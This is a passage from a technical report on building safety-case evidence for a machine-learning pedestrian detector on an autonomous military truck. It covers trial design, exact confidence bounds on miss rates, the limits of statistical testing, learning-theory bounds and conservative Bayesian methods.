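The evidence should include a plan that limits repeat encounters and a record of who took part, where and when. If there are no misses to check for clustering, reviewers can look at the detector's scores instead. If scores for the same soldier are much more alike than scores for different soldiers, the encounters are probably not independent.

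#### The labels are right

The most important label in this trial is the record that a person was present. Annotators who use the detector's output to find people in the video may never notice the people it missed. If the record omits three such people, the true result is three misses in 303 encounters, and the bound rises to about one in 40.

Position trackers carried by the soldiers would give a record independent of the detector. Without trackers, two annotators could work separately, neither seeing the detector's output, and report how often they disagreed. In the stop-sign example, the team trains its annotators and checks a random sample of their boxes. This should catch badly drawn boxes but is less likely to reveal a person everyone overlooked.

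#### The tested model is the fielded one

Because converting a model for the vehicle's computer can change its behaviour, Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware.

For the truck, a digital fingerprint of the model file can show that the file has not changed. The fingerprint does not cover the camera, the lens or the software that prepares the images, so the project needs configuration records for those too. The team can also replay the trial recordings through the truck's computer and compare its answers for each encounter with those from the trial. Replaying is inexpensive but does not test the camera, so the original trial should use the production model of the camera. The claim should also name the software version, because a fleet may run several versions during an update.

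#### The developers never used the test data

The simplest evidence that the developers never saw the trial data is the date the team froze the model. If they froze it before the trial began, the data did not exist during development. If the data are older than the model, the project needs access records instead.

If the detector fails a trial and the team retrains it on the trial recordings, those encounters become development data, and the team needs new encounters to calculate the next bound.

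Careful trial design and good records can largely settle the claims about independence, labels, the model and the test data. The claim that the tests represent real use is harder to support, and is probably the weakest part of the branch, because it includes a prediction about where and how the army will drive the truck.

### The bound alone or beside other evidence

A project could use the bound as the main support for its claim about the detector. This is practical when the target is one in 100, because the trial needs only about 300 encounters and a reviewer can check the calculation in minutes. But without the radar brake, the target would be one in 10,000 and the trial would need about 30,000 encounters.

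A safety case that relies on the bound alone is also fragile, because one false supporting claim is enough to defeat it. Even when all the supporting claims are true, the bound can hide a weakness, such as poor performance on kneeling people, and a single trial does not provide the diverse evidence that Def Stan 00-056 requires.

The alternative is to make the bound one leg of the argument, as in Adelard's ML sensor template. Evidence from development forms the other leg, and a side claim sets out how much confidence the two legs give together. Bloomfield and colleagues call this side claim "extremely important and technically challenging". One option, covered in a later section, is to use the development evidence to set a starting belief about the failure rate, then update that belief with the trial results.

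#### Process evidence

Some process evidence supports the assumptions behind the bound. The log from AMLAS's data stage helps to show that the developers never used the test data, and the deployment records help to show that the tested model is the fielded one. A team that also presented these records as a separate leg of the argument would be counting them twice. Evidence that the training data include kneeling soldiers, or that the team searched for weaknesses and corrected them, does add separate support, because it addresses causes of failure that an average miss rate can hide.

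#### Formal analysis

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's output stays the same for every input within a defined range. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert to find how much fog the detector can tolerate before it breaches its requirement. A similar analysis could help set the fog limit in the truck's ODD. The trial would help little with this, because few of its 300 encounters would take place near the limit. But the proof covers only the images the team analyses, with fog simulated by a formula. The techniques also cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

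Some researchers want to include such evidence in the failure estimate itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues make three objections to ordinary test accuracy in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, the first version of the underwater vehicle study by Dong and colleagues. Test sets rarely match the operational profile, they cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and test accuracy does not measure robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the answer.

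The objection about the operational profile is strong. The coverage objection is weaker because a random sample's precision depends on the number of cases in it, and hardly at all on the fraction of possible inputs it covers. A lack of robustness should also show up as misses in a representative trial, in proportion to how often it matters in use. Robustness evidence is more valuable when the trial is not quite representative, or when an enemy is looking for inputs that fool the detector.

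#### A monitor

An environment guard that stops the truck in fog supports the bound by keeping the truck in the conditions the trial covered. The radar brake protects people even when the bound is wrong. Suppose the true miss rate is one in 20. At the encounter rate used earlier, the truck would strike someone once in 200 hours without the brake, and about once in 20,000 hours with a brake that fails independently, which is still five times the target rate.

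A guard can share the detector's weaknesses, as the radar brake does in fog. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that an oversensitive guard can make the whole system less safe. The project therefore needs evidence for the guard as well.

For the truck, the second approach is better. The bound directly measures the detector's performance, the development evidence and formal analysis address weaknesses that the average could hide, and the brake limits the harm if the whole branch is wrong.

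### Defence applications so far

Published defence work contains many argument structures but much less evidence from real equipment. In 2019 the consultancy Frazer-Nash led a study for Dstl of which safety arguments are possible for autonomous systems that use ML. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) deliberately kept to generic arguments in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*. Adelard's 2021 templates are also generic.

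Zhao and colleagues, who included two Dstl researchers, wrote an argument for each step from the hazard analysis to the detector's failure probability. Their underwater vehicle was simulated, so the study shows that the parts of such an argument can fit together, but not that the resulting estimate would hold at sea.

In the most recent example, Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, spoke at the Undersea Defence Technology conference in April 2026 about ML for naval electro-optic sensors, such as cameras and thermal imagers. According to the programme entry, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) aligned the assurance of these sensors with AMLAS and made it stricter as the system became more autonomous. This is sensible because an operator who approves every action can catch some errors that one who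 only supervises would miss.

The framework also includes health monitoring, fault-tolerant operation and watchdogs, which are simple mechanisms that react when software stops responding. Murali identified hazards by combining Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covered malfunctions, with the ISO 21448 approach, which covered equipment that works as designed but in an unsuitable environment.

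The programme entry reports no miss rate, uncertainty bound or trial result, and does not mention a regulator accepting a safety case. The talk is therefore good evidence that a large defence supplier is working with AMLAS, but not that the method has produced a convincing case for a naval sensor.

AMLAS has a longer record in civilian work. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page lists three published examples: a satellite system that detects wildfires, the pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A military project can reuse the structure of these cases but has to collect its own evidence of performance.

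It may also have to change who provides the evidence. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Royal Navy safety case combines a certificate that equipment is "safe to operate" with a declaration that trained people will "operate safely". The paper proposes merging the two for autonomous weapons that contain AI, because such a weapon does part of the operator's job. The same reasoning applies to the truck. The army used to rely on a driver's training and licence as evidence that someone would notice a person on the track. That evidence now has to come from the detector's branch of the safety case.

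## Bounding the failure rate from test results

The detector's branch of the safety case uses a trial without a miss to support an upper limit of one in 100 on the miss rate. The same calculation gives the trial length needed for any other target and shows why some targets would require a trial too long to run.

### A trial without a miss

Let p be the detector's true miss rate, which is unknown. The detector has a 1 − p chance of finding the person in one randomly drawn encounter. If the encounters are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance of finding everyone in n encounters is (1 − p)^n.

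A poor detector is very unlikely to get through a long trial without a miss. If it misses one person in 20, its chance of a clean run of 299 encounters is less than one in four million. If it misses one in 100, its chance is just under 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which a clean trial would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 299 encounters, the bound is 0.997%, which meets the truck's target of one in 100. With 298, it is slightly above 1%, so the trial needs at least 299 encounters. For long trials, the bound is close to 3/n, and engineers often use this "rule of three" for quick estimates.

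Without its radar brake, the truck would need a target of one in 10,000, and showing that the detector meets it would take 29,956 encounters without a miss. Suppose the army records the detector's output on ten trucks with human drivers, each driven 2,000 hours a year and meeting someone every ten hours. These trucks would collect 299 encounters in about eight weeks but would need 15 years to collect 29,956.

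### When the detector misses someone

If the detector misses someone, the team can still calculate a bound. It looks for the miss rate u at which a trial would produce that many misses or fewer only 5% of the time. For k misses in n encounters, u is the solution of:

Σ C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05, adding the terms from i = 0 to i = k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters are misses. When k is zero, only the first term remains and the equation reduces to the one above. Statisticians call u the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, after Clopper and Pearson, who published the method in 1934. They also call it "exact" because it uses the true probability of each number of misses rather than an approximation.

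One miss in 299 encounters gives a bound of 1.58%, or about one in 63, so the detector fails. To support a bound of one in 100, the trial needs 473 encounters if there is one miss and 628 if there are two.

A longer trial costs more but is fairer to a good detector. *Available Guardrails* studies AI systems that answer only some of the questions put to them, and *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate, before any testing, the chance that a system with a given error rate will pass. For the truck, the calculation gives:

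| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A supplier who agrees to the shortest trial therefore has a one in four chance of failing it, even if the detector is ten times better than the target. A detector only twice as good as the target needs a trial of roughly 1,900 encounters to have an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true miss rate of 0.9% needs almost 60,000. Improving a detector is usually cheaper than running a trial long enough to show that it barely meets the target.

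Some teams use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which assumes that errors in the measured rate follow a bell curve. With no misses it gives an upper bound of zero, which is absurd. With one miss in 299 encounters it gives 0.88%, so a detector that fails by the exact method would pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control software that learned by trial and error, calls such approximations "strictly unsafe" for critical guarantees and uses the exact method, Clopper-Pearson, instead. This method achieves at least its stated confidence level for any sample size and true failure rate, if the trials are independent and all come from the same conditions of use.

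### The limit shown in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer that may fail on at most one 10-hour flight in a billion. A computer that just meets this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the computer meets the target, using a test with no failures, would take about three times as long.

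Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In their analysis, an observer who has no earlier opinion of a program and sees it run for some period without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can give even odds on another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would need to have watched the program run for a billion hours without failure.

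If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini considered that rate a reasonable target, since an aircraft has many critical systems, but nobody can show by testing that a system achieves it.

#### Finding and fixing faults

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to examine whether developers could do better by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

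Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing in data from a real command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

A correction can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. This is a good reason to restart the count after retraining a detector. Retraining can change every weight in the model, so 250 clean encounters with the old version are little evidence of how the new one will perform.

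#### Faster tests and partial proofs

The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely. The computer in Butler and Finelli's example receives ten inputs a second. If it received one a day, and engineers could still test ten a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A weapon that makes one decision per mission has some of this advantage.

Computing time is rarely the main constraint on testing an ML component. A computer can replay 30,000 separate encounters in a few hours, but someone must first record them and establish the right answer for each. Simulation can generate encounters quickly, but the bound then applies only to the failure rate in simulation.

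Engineers can also reduce the number of tests needed by proving that a program works correctly on most of its inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines such proofs with random testing. If the unproved inputs make up a share w of those met in use, the number of tests needed is multiplied by w. For a target of one failure in a billion and a share of one in 1,000, about three million tests would be enough, instead of three billion.

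This helps with ordinary programs, because testers can generate as many inputs as they like from the unproved part, but it would help the truck much less. Suppose engineers could prove that the detector finds everyone in 90% of encounters. They would then need 2,995 encounters without a failure from the difficult 10%, and collecting those in normal driving would still mean recording about 30,000 encounters in all. They would save time only by staging the difficult ones. They would also need to know that the difficult share is 10%, and the method does not yet allow for errors in that estimate. Worse, a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels.

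### What follows for weapons and aircraft

The table gives the failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence for several targets. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year.

| Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 flying hours | 300 hours | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 flying hours | 30,000 hours | 1 year |
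| 1 in 100 million flying hours | 300 million hours | 10,000 years |
| 1 in a billion flying hours | 3 billion hours | 100,000 years |

The Military Aviation Authority's benchmarks for design safety span this range, depending on the type of aircraft. A statistical trial could therefore provide most of the evidence needed for an AI component in a small drone, but almost none for one that a large crewed aircraft depends on.

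Civil aviation is a good precedent for controlling how people write software but a poor one for measuring very low failure rates, because nobody measured them. It is sometimes cited as proof that regulators can enforce such rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for certifying AI, contrasts AI's lack of verifiable risk thresholds with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. It also credits the software standard DO-178 with a record of no commercial air crashes caused by failures in software certified under it. But DO-178 relies on a strict, traceable development process, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults.

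According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding integrity level, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Military failure-rate targets are often less strict than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini attributed this to a trade-off between protection from an enemy, which tends to require sophisticated technology, and protection from the system's own faults, which requires simple and conservative designs. A less strict target is easier to demonstrate, but each test of a weapon may destroy it.

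Suppose a missile's seeker is allowed to pick the wrong object at most once in 1,000 firings. Thirty live firings without an error, already an expensive trial, support an upper bound of only 9.5% on the error rate. Supporting a bound of one in 1,000 would use up 2,995 missiles, all fired without an error. The project could instead carry the seeker under an aircraft and record what it would have attacked, which is much cheaper, but it would then need other evidence that the seeker behaves the same way after launch.

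Weapons also have to withstand enemy attack. Adelard thinks trials and experience are unlikely to provide enough evidence by themselves for an autonomous system, especially once security threats are considered.

The practical solution is usually to change the design, as with the truck's radar brake, so that nobody has to demonstrate a very low failure rate for the AI. The argument then depends on the two sensors failing independently. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in systems that compare the answers of several separately written programs. At very low failure rates, no feasible experiment can confirm that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explained that programs often do not fail independently, even when separate teams write them, because some inputs are harder than others and are likely to make more than one program fail.

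If the design can't be changed in this way, the project has to rely on other evidence, accept a weaker claim, or leave the AI out of that function. Evidence about the development process can strengthen a bound, as the next section explains, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it does not improve the bound by several orders of magnitude.

### A thousand frames from 20 encounters

The most common way to get an impressively low bound from a small test is to count the wrong unit as a trial. Suppose the truck's camera records 20 encounters, with 50 video frames of each, and the detector finds the person in all 1,000 frames. The bound is 0.3% if the team counts each frame as a trial, but 14% if it counts each encounter.

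The larger figure is the right one for the truck because the safety claim is about missed people, and frames from the same encounter are not independent.

The frames may still contain some extra information, since people move and the light changes. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula in such cases: N frames are equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones, where m is the number of frames in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. The 1,000 frames would be equivalent to about 170 independent ones if the correlation were 0.1, and only 39 if it were 0.5. But the team can't estimate the correlation from a trial without misses, so the safe choice is to assume that it is 1 and count encounters rather than frames.

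A military example shows how easily this problem can arise. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, works through a hypothetical detector that helps a tanker aircraft find the aircraft it is about to refuel. The data come from flight-test videos and a simulator. One requirement is that each image belong to only one of the training and testing data sets.

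This rule prevents exact duplicates, but it would allow neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and the test data. Assigning each whole flight to a single set would prevent that. Flights would also be the natural unit to count as trials when calculating a bound. Twelve trials without a failure support an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so a project with 40,000 test images from 12 flights should be very cautious about any lower bound than that.

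### Testing until the result is good

The 95% confidence level applies to one trial whose length and pass mark the team chose in advance. A detector that misses one person in 100 has a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. If the supplier can repeat the trial with new encounters until the detector passes, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is 40%.

A less obvious version is to extend a trial that is going badly. The team plans 299 encounters and gets one miss, so it continues to 473, and after a second miss it continues to 628. Each of these trials would be valid if the team had chosen it at the start, but extending the trial gives the same detector three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%.

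The team can avoid this by fixing the length of the trial. To allow several attempts, it can divide the permitted 5% error among them. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, every attempt needs 528 clean encounters instead of 299. The team could also use a "time-uniform" bound, which remains valid however often it looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* includes such bounds and reports that they require more tests but don't change how the number grows as the target becomes stricter. They suit a fleet that collects encounters continuously, where the team wants to check results before reaching a planned total.

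### Reusing the test data

Developers can get the same unfair advantage without running a new trial. Suppose they test 20 versions of the detector on the same 299 encounters, and each version misses one person in 100 on average. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses no one in the test. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which lowers this figure, but developers can't rely on that without evidence.

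If all 20 versions existed before the test, the team can again divide the 5% and would need 597 clean encounters. This correction is not enough when developers study the results and design the next version in response, so they then need new data for the final bound.

In a correction to an earlier study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), allows developers to evaluate several models on one test set, but warns that this needs careful control to avoid invalidating the guarantees. For a safety case, the simplest control is a log of every time anyone ran a model on the test data, and a bound without such a log deserves little trust.

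### Mixing easy and hard conditions

A trial can also produce a good result because most of it was easy. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000 by day and one in ten at dusk, and the trial has 290 encounters by day and nine at dusk. The detector has a 29% chance of missing no one, which would support an upper bound of one in 100 on its miss rate. If a fifth of real encounters happen at dusk, the true miss rate is one in 48.

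The team should therefore report each important condition separately. Nine clean encounters at dusk support a bound of only 28%, which would show a reviewer how little evidence the trial provides about dusk. To claim a bound of one in 100 both by day and at dusk, the team needs 299 clean encounters in each condition.

Testing equally in each condition does not solve the problem either. The requirements for the refuelling detector say that each of four lighting conditions, such as "cloudy morning" and "sunny afternoon", must make up 25% of each main data set. This ensures that no condition is neglected, but a single failure rate from such data applies only to flying equally often in all four conditions, which probably no air force does. With 300 independent, failure-free trials divided equally, the bound for each condition is 3.9%, and the bound of 1% applies only to the equal mixture. Adjusting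 the result to the expected mix of use takes a further calculation, which is covered with the methods in the next section.

### Bounds from learning theory

Machine learning researchers have their own bounds, which they developed to explain why a model that does well on its training data also does well on new data. The simplest starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent trials, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the measured rate by more than a margin t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives:

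t = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 299 clean encounters, Hoeffding's margin is 7.1%, whereas the exact method gives 1.0%. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is much weaker because it allows for the variation of a detector that fails half the time, and a detector that rarely fails gives much steadier results. The gap widens as the target becomes stricter, since Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of encounters. Under Hoeffding's bound, supporting a failure rate of at most one in 100 requires 14,979 clean encounters, and supporting one in 10,000 requires about 150 million.

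Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images developers need for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. The developers choose a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the model's performance on the data they have and its performance in general. This tolerance must fit within the 2.4-percentage-point margin between the required miss rate of 10% of images and the 12.4% that the design can withstand. For a tolerance equal to that margin, the simplest form of the inequality requires about 2,600 independent images. The exact method would need roughly a fifth as many. Hoeffding's inequality is acceptable for rough planning at miss rates like these, but a supplier who used it for the truck's final bound would waste most of the evidence.

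#### Why large networks defeat these bounds

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that was fixed before anyone saw the data. Researchers often want a bound based on the training data, so that they don't have to collect a separate test set. But training picks the model that fits those data best, which is the same problem as picking the best of 20 versions, but with an enormous number of possible versions.

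The standard remedy is the union bound, which divides the permitted error among all the models that training could have produced. With M possible models, the margin becomes √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n). A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2^8,000 possible versions. With a million independent training images, its margin is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to be informative. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. With the same images, its margin is more than 300 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%.

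Later methods can give much smaller margins by taking into account the size of the weights, or how far training moved the model from its starting point. European aviation researchers have examined whether such methods are good enough for certification.

#### The European aviation studies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first worked with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight software, on a joint study that ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Among other things, they investigated how well neural networks perform on data they have not seen. Cima and colleagues moved from theory to practice in the follow-up, and stressed that a guarantee obtained on the developers' computers must still hold on the aircraft's own hardware.

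In a later two-year project, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested the bounds. They started with a public set of clothing pictures, then moved to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between a drone and other aircraft. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes the results.

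EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) reports in its executive summary that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, and gave some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but were inconclusive for deep networks. The results also depended on the network's architecture, which ruled out generalising from one method. The report warns that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with performance on new data, so a model can score better on the measure and do worse in use.

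These findings make it less likely that a proof can replace trials for a camera-based detector, which is usually a deep network. The collision-avoidance task is more promising, but it is unusual because the network imitates a set of lookup tables. Engineers therefore already have the right answer for every table entry and can compare the network with the tables directly.

The researchers still recommended using the bounds early in a project, to help decide how much data it needs, and again after training, alongside statistical tests, simulation and a close study of the errors. They also asked what kinds of errors make up the remaining 5% when a model is 95% accurate.

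Newer work mostly avoids the problem by treating the finished model as a black box. *CORE-RL* and *Available Guardrails* both apply the Clopper-Pearson method to test results, so the number of weights does not affect the bound. A network with a billion weights needs the same 299 clean encounters as one with a thousand to support a failure-rate bound of one in 100. Developers cannot use those encounters for training, which is a small loss at 299 but a considerable one at 29,956.

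## Adding prior evidence and expected use to a bound

The truck's 299 encounters without a miss support the same bound whether the detector comes from an experienced team or a student project, because the classical calculation uses only the numbers of encounters and misses. The bound also applies to real use only if the trial had the same mix of conditions. Other methods let a project team include what it knew about the detector before the trial, or correct for the mix of conditions. These methods can support stronger claims than the test counts alone, but they require additional assumptions that someone has to defend.

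### A partial belief and its worst case

The example of the 100 rival detectors showed that a confidence level gives the probability that a claim is true only when combined with an earlier view of how good the detectors are likely to be. Bayesian inference starts from such a view, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible miss rate, but few engineers could defend one in detail.

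The amount of testing needed depends on the prior, even among priors meant to be neutral. If all miss rates are considered equally likely beforehand, 298 encounters without a miss give a 95% probability that the detector misses at most one person in 100. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for representing a lack of prior knowledge, about 190 are enough.

Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for critical software such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor needs to state only the part of a prior that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000". Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the claim the least support. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses a statement of the same form,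 with the same two numbers, about a robot's chance of catastrophic failure from an unsafe state.

The worst prior is easy to find when the trial has no misses. Let ε be the miss rate in the assessor's belief (one in 1,000), θ the assessor's confidence in that belief (90%), p the claimed limit (one in 100) and n the number of encounters in the trial. A detector with miss rate x has a (1 − x)^n chance of missing none of them.

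- The 90% belongs to miss rates between zero and ε. The trial supports these rates least if the detector is as bad as the belief allows, so the worst prior puts the whole 90% at ε.
- The remaining 10% could be anywhere above ε. It does most damage just above p, where the claim is false but a clean trial is as likely as it can be for a detector that breaks the claim.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest probability that the claim is true:

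confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With 83 encounters, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 92% chance of a clean trial, and one that misses one in 100 has a 43% chance. The confidence is 0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.43), which is just over 95%. Solving for n gives the length of trial needed for 95% confidence:

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

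| How sure the assessor is of one in 1,000 before the trial | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in one in 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 56% | 299 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

An assessor who is only 50% sure therefore needs a longer trial than the classical method requires. The methods can differ because only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this detector is good enough, given the assessor's belief.

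*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

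The method cannot support a claim stricter than the assessor's original belief. If the assessor starts only with 90% confidence in a limit of one in 1,000, that confidence stays at 90% however long the clean trial lasts, and the worst case gives no support to any stricter limit. The classical method would support one in 1,000 after 2,995 clean encounters. Even a slightly weaker limit of 1.1 in 1,000 would take 7,465 clean encounters, compared with 2,722 by the classical method.

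Without the radar brake, the truck's target is one in 10,000. An assessor who was 90% sure that the truck achieved one in 100,000 would need about 8,300 clean encounters. The ten trucks with human drivers could record these in about four years instead of 15, but the assessor would have to justify a much more ambitious belief.

### What could justify the 90%

Most of the reduction in trial length depends on the strength of the prior belief. If that belief should have been 70%, the 83 clean encounters give only 83% confidence. If it is 95%, the assessor needs no trial. A supplier who can choose the prior belief can therefore largely choose the length of the trial.

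Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems passing similar checks that proved as good as intended after long use. The assessor then lowers this figure to allow for doubts about the records. For a self-driving car, they expect much of the prior belief to come from a simple, conventionally verified safety subsystem that can stop the car.

That argument would work for the truck's radar brake but not for the detector, because a good brake makes a collision less likely without changing how many people the camera misses. The project could apply the method to the whole truck, counting the people both sensors miss, and the evidence about the brake would then be relevant.

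For the detector alone, the obvious history to use is the supplier's earlier detectors. Suppose that 18 out of 20 proved to miss at most one person in 1,000. The observed success rate is 90%, but because the sample is small, the 95% lower limit on the supplier's success rate is only 72%. At 72%, the trial needs about 220 clean encounters. Collecting the history also takes a lot of testing, because it takes about 3,000 clean encounters to show that one detector misses at most one person in 1,000. Even then, somebody has to argue that the new detector resembles the old ones, which is difficult if it uses a different type of network or has to find soldiers in camouflage for the first time.

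Process evidence is weaker still for this purpose. AMLAS records can show that a team worked carefully, but nobody knows what fraction of carefully developed detectors miss at most one person in 1,000. Simulated encounters help if the simulator is realistic, which has to be shown separately. For most military detectors, a prior confidence of 90% would probably be an expert's opinion with little data behind it. A figure of 50% would often be easier to defend, but the classical trial would then be shorter than the one that uses the prior.

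If a project uses the method, the assessor should be independent of the supplier and should record the belief and the reasons for it before the trial. An assessor who chooses the figure after 83 clean encounters could pick one that makes 83 sufficient. The evidence for the belief must also exclude the trial, or the project will count the same encounters twice.

### A miss, a new version and related encounters

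The early versions of the method allowed for no failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to trials with a few. The assessor now has to state the lowest miss rate that is physically possible, say one in a million, because the worst prior now puts the 90% at that rate, where even one miss is very unlikely. With one miss, the truck's trial needs about 990 encounters, compared with 473 by the classical method.

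The supplier is therefore gambling that the detector will miss no one during the trial. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 92% chance of completing 83 encounters without a miss, compared with 74% in the classical trial. But if it misses someone, the required trial becomes about 12 times as long.

The method can also give partial credit for tests of an earlier version. Suppose the old detector passed its 83 encounters and the supplier then retrained it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old encounters count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs another 24 clean encounters, and at 80% it needs 218. That is more than the 83 needed for a new detector with the original 90% belief, because the assessor now has no direct belief about the new version and believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

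A better record for the old detector can even lengthen the new detector's trial. At 80% certainty, 10,000 clean encounters with the old detector would raise the requirement from 218 to about 1,300. The worst prior puts the detector's miss rate at one in 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with such a long perfect record. The record fits better with the possibility that the old detector was almost perfect and the new one is worse. An assessor could avoid this with a more detailed belief about the old detector, if there were evidence for one, or could still use the classical method, which requires 299 encounters.

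*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a different quantity, the probability that the system will handle its next demands without a failure. The solution allows for past failures and beliefs about any number of ranges. After 83 clean encounters and with the same 90% belief, the truck's detector is guaranteed only a 34% chance of missing nobody in the next 1,000 encounters. A commander may find this more informative than 95% confidence in a bound of one in 100.

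The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 10% at a miss rate of about one in 275 rather than slightly above one in 100. Using the earlier prior would give 35%, which is slightly too optimistic here. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. A supplier who reports several figures from one trial has to repeat the worst-case calculation for each.

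All these results assume independent encounters. Suppose half of all misses are followed by another miss, perhaps because the truck meets several people in the same bad light. A detector that misses one person in 100 overall would then have a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss, instead of 5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related. According to Salako and Muhammad, such work shows that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result. For the truck, spreading the encounters over more people, days and places is probably cheaper than modelling the dependence.

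### Estimating how often each condition occurs

A project can also add the operational profile. The trial in the previous section had no misses in 290 encounters by day and nine at dusk. If a fifth of real encounters happen at dusk, the team corrects the bound by considering every pair of day and dusk miss rates that would give this trial at least a 5% chance of having no misses. The corrected bound is the highest overall miss rate that any of these pairs would produce in real use.

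The worst pair of miss rates is 0% by day and 28% at dusk. A fifth of encounters in real use are at dusk, so the trial supports a bound of 5.7% on the overall miss rate, rather than 1%. The correction would not raise the bound if the trial had the same mix of day and dusk encounters as real use. With 60 of the 300 encounters at dusk, the same calculation would have given 1%.

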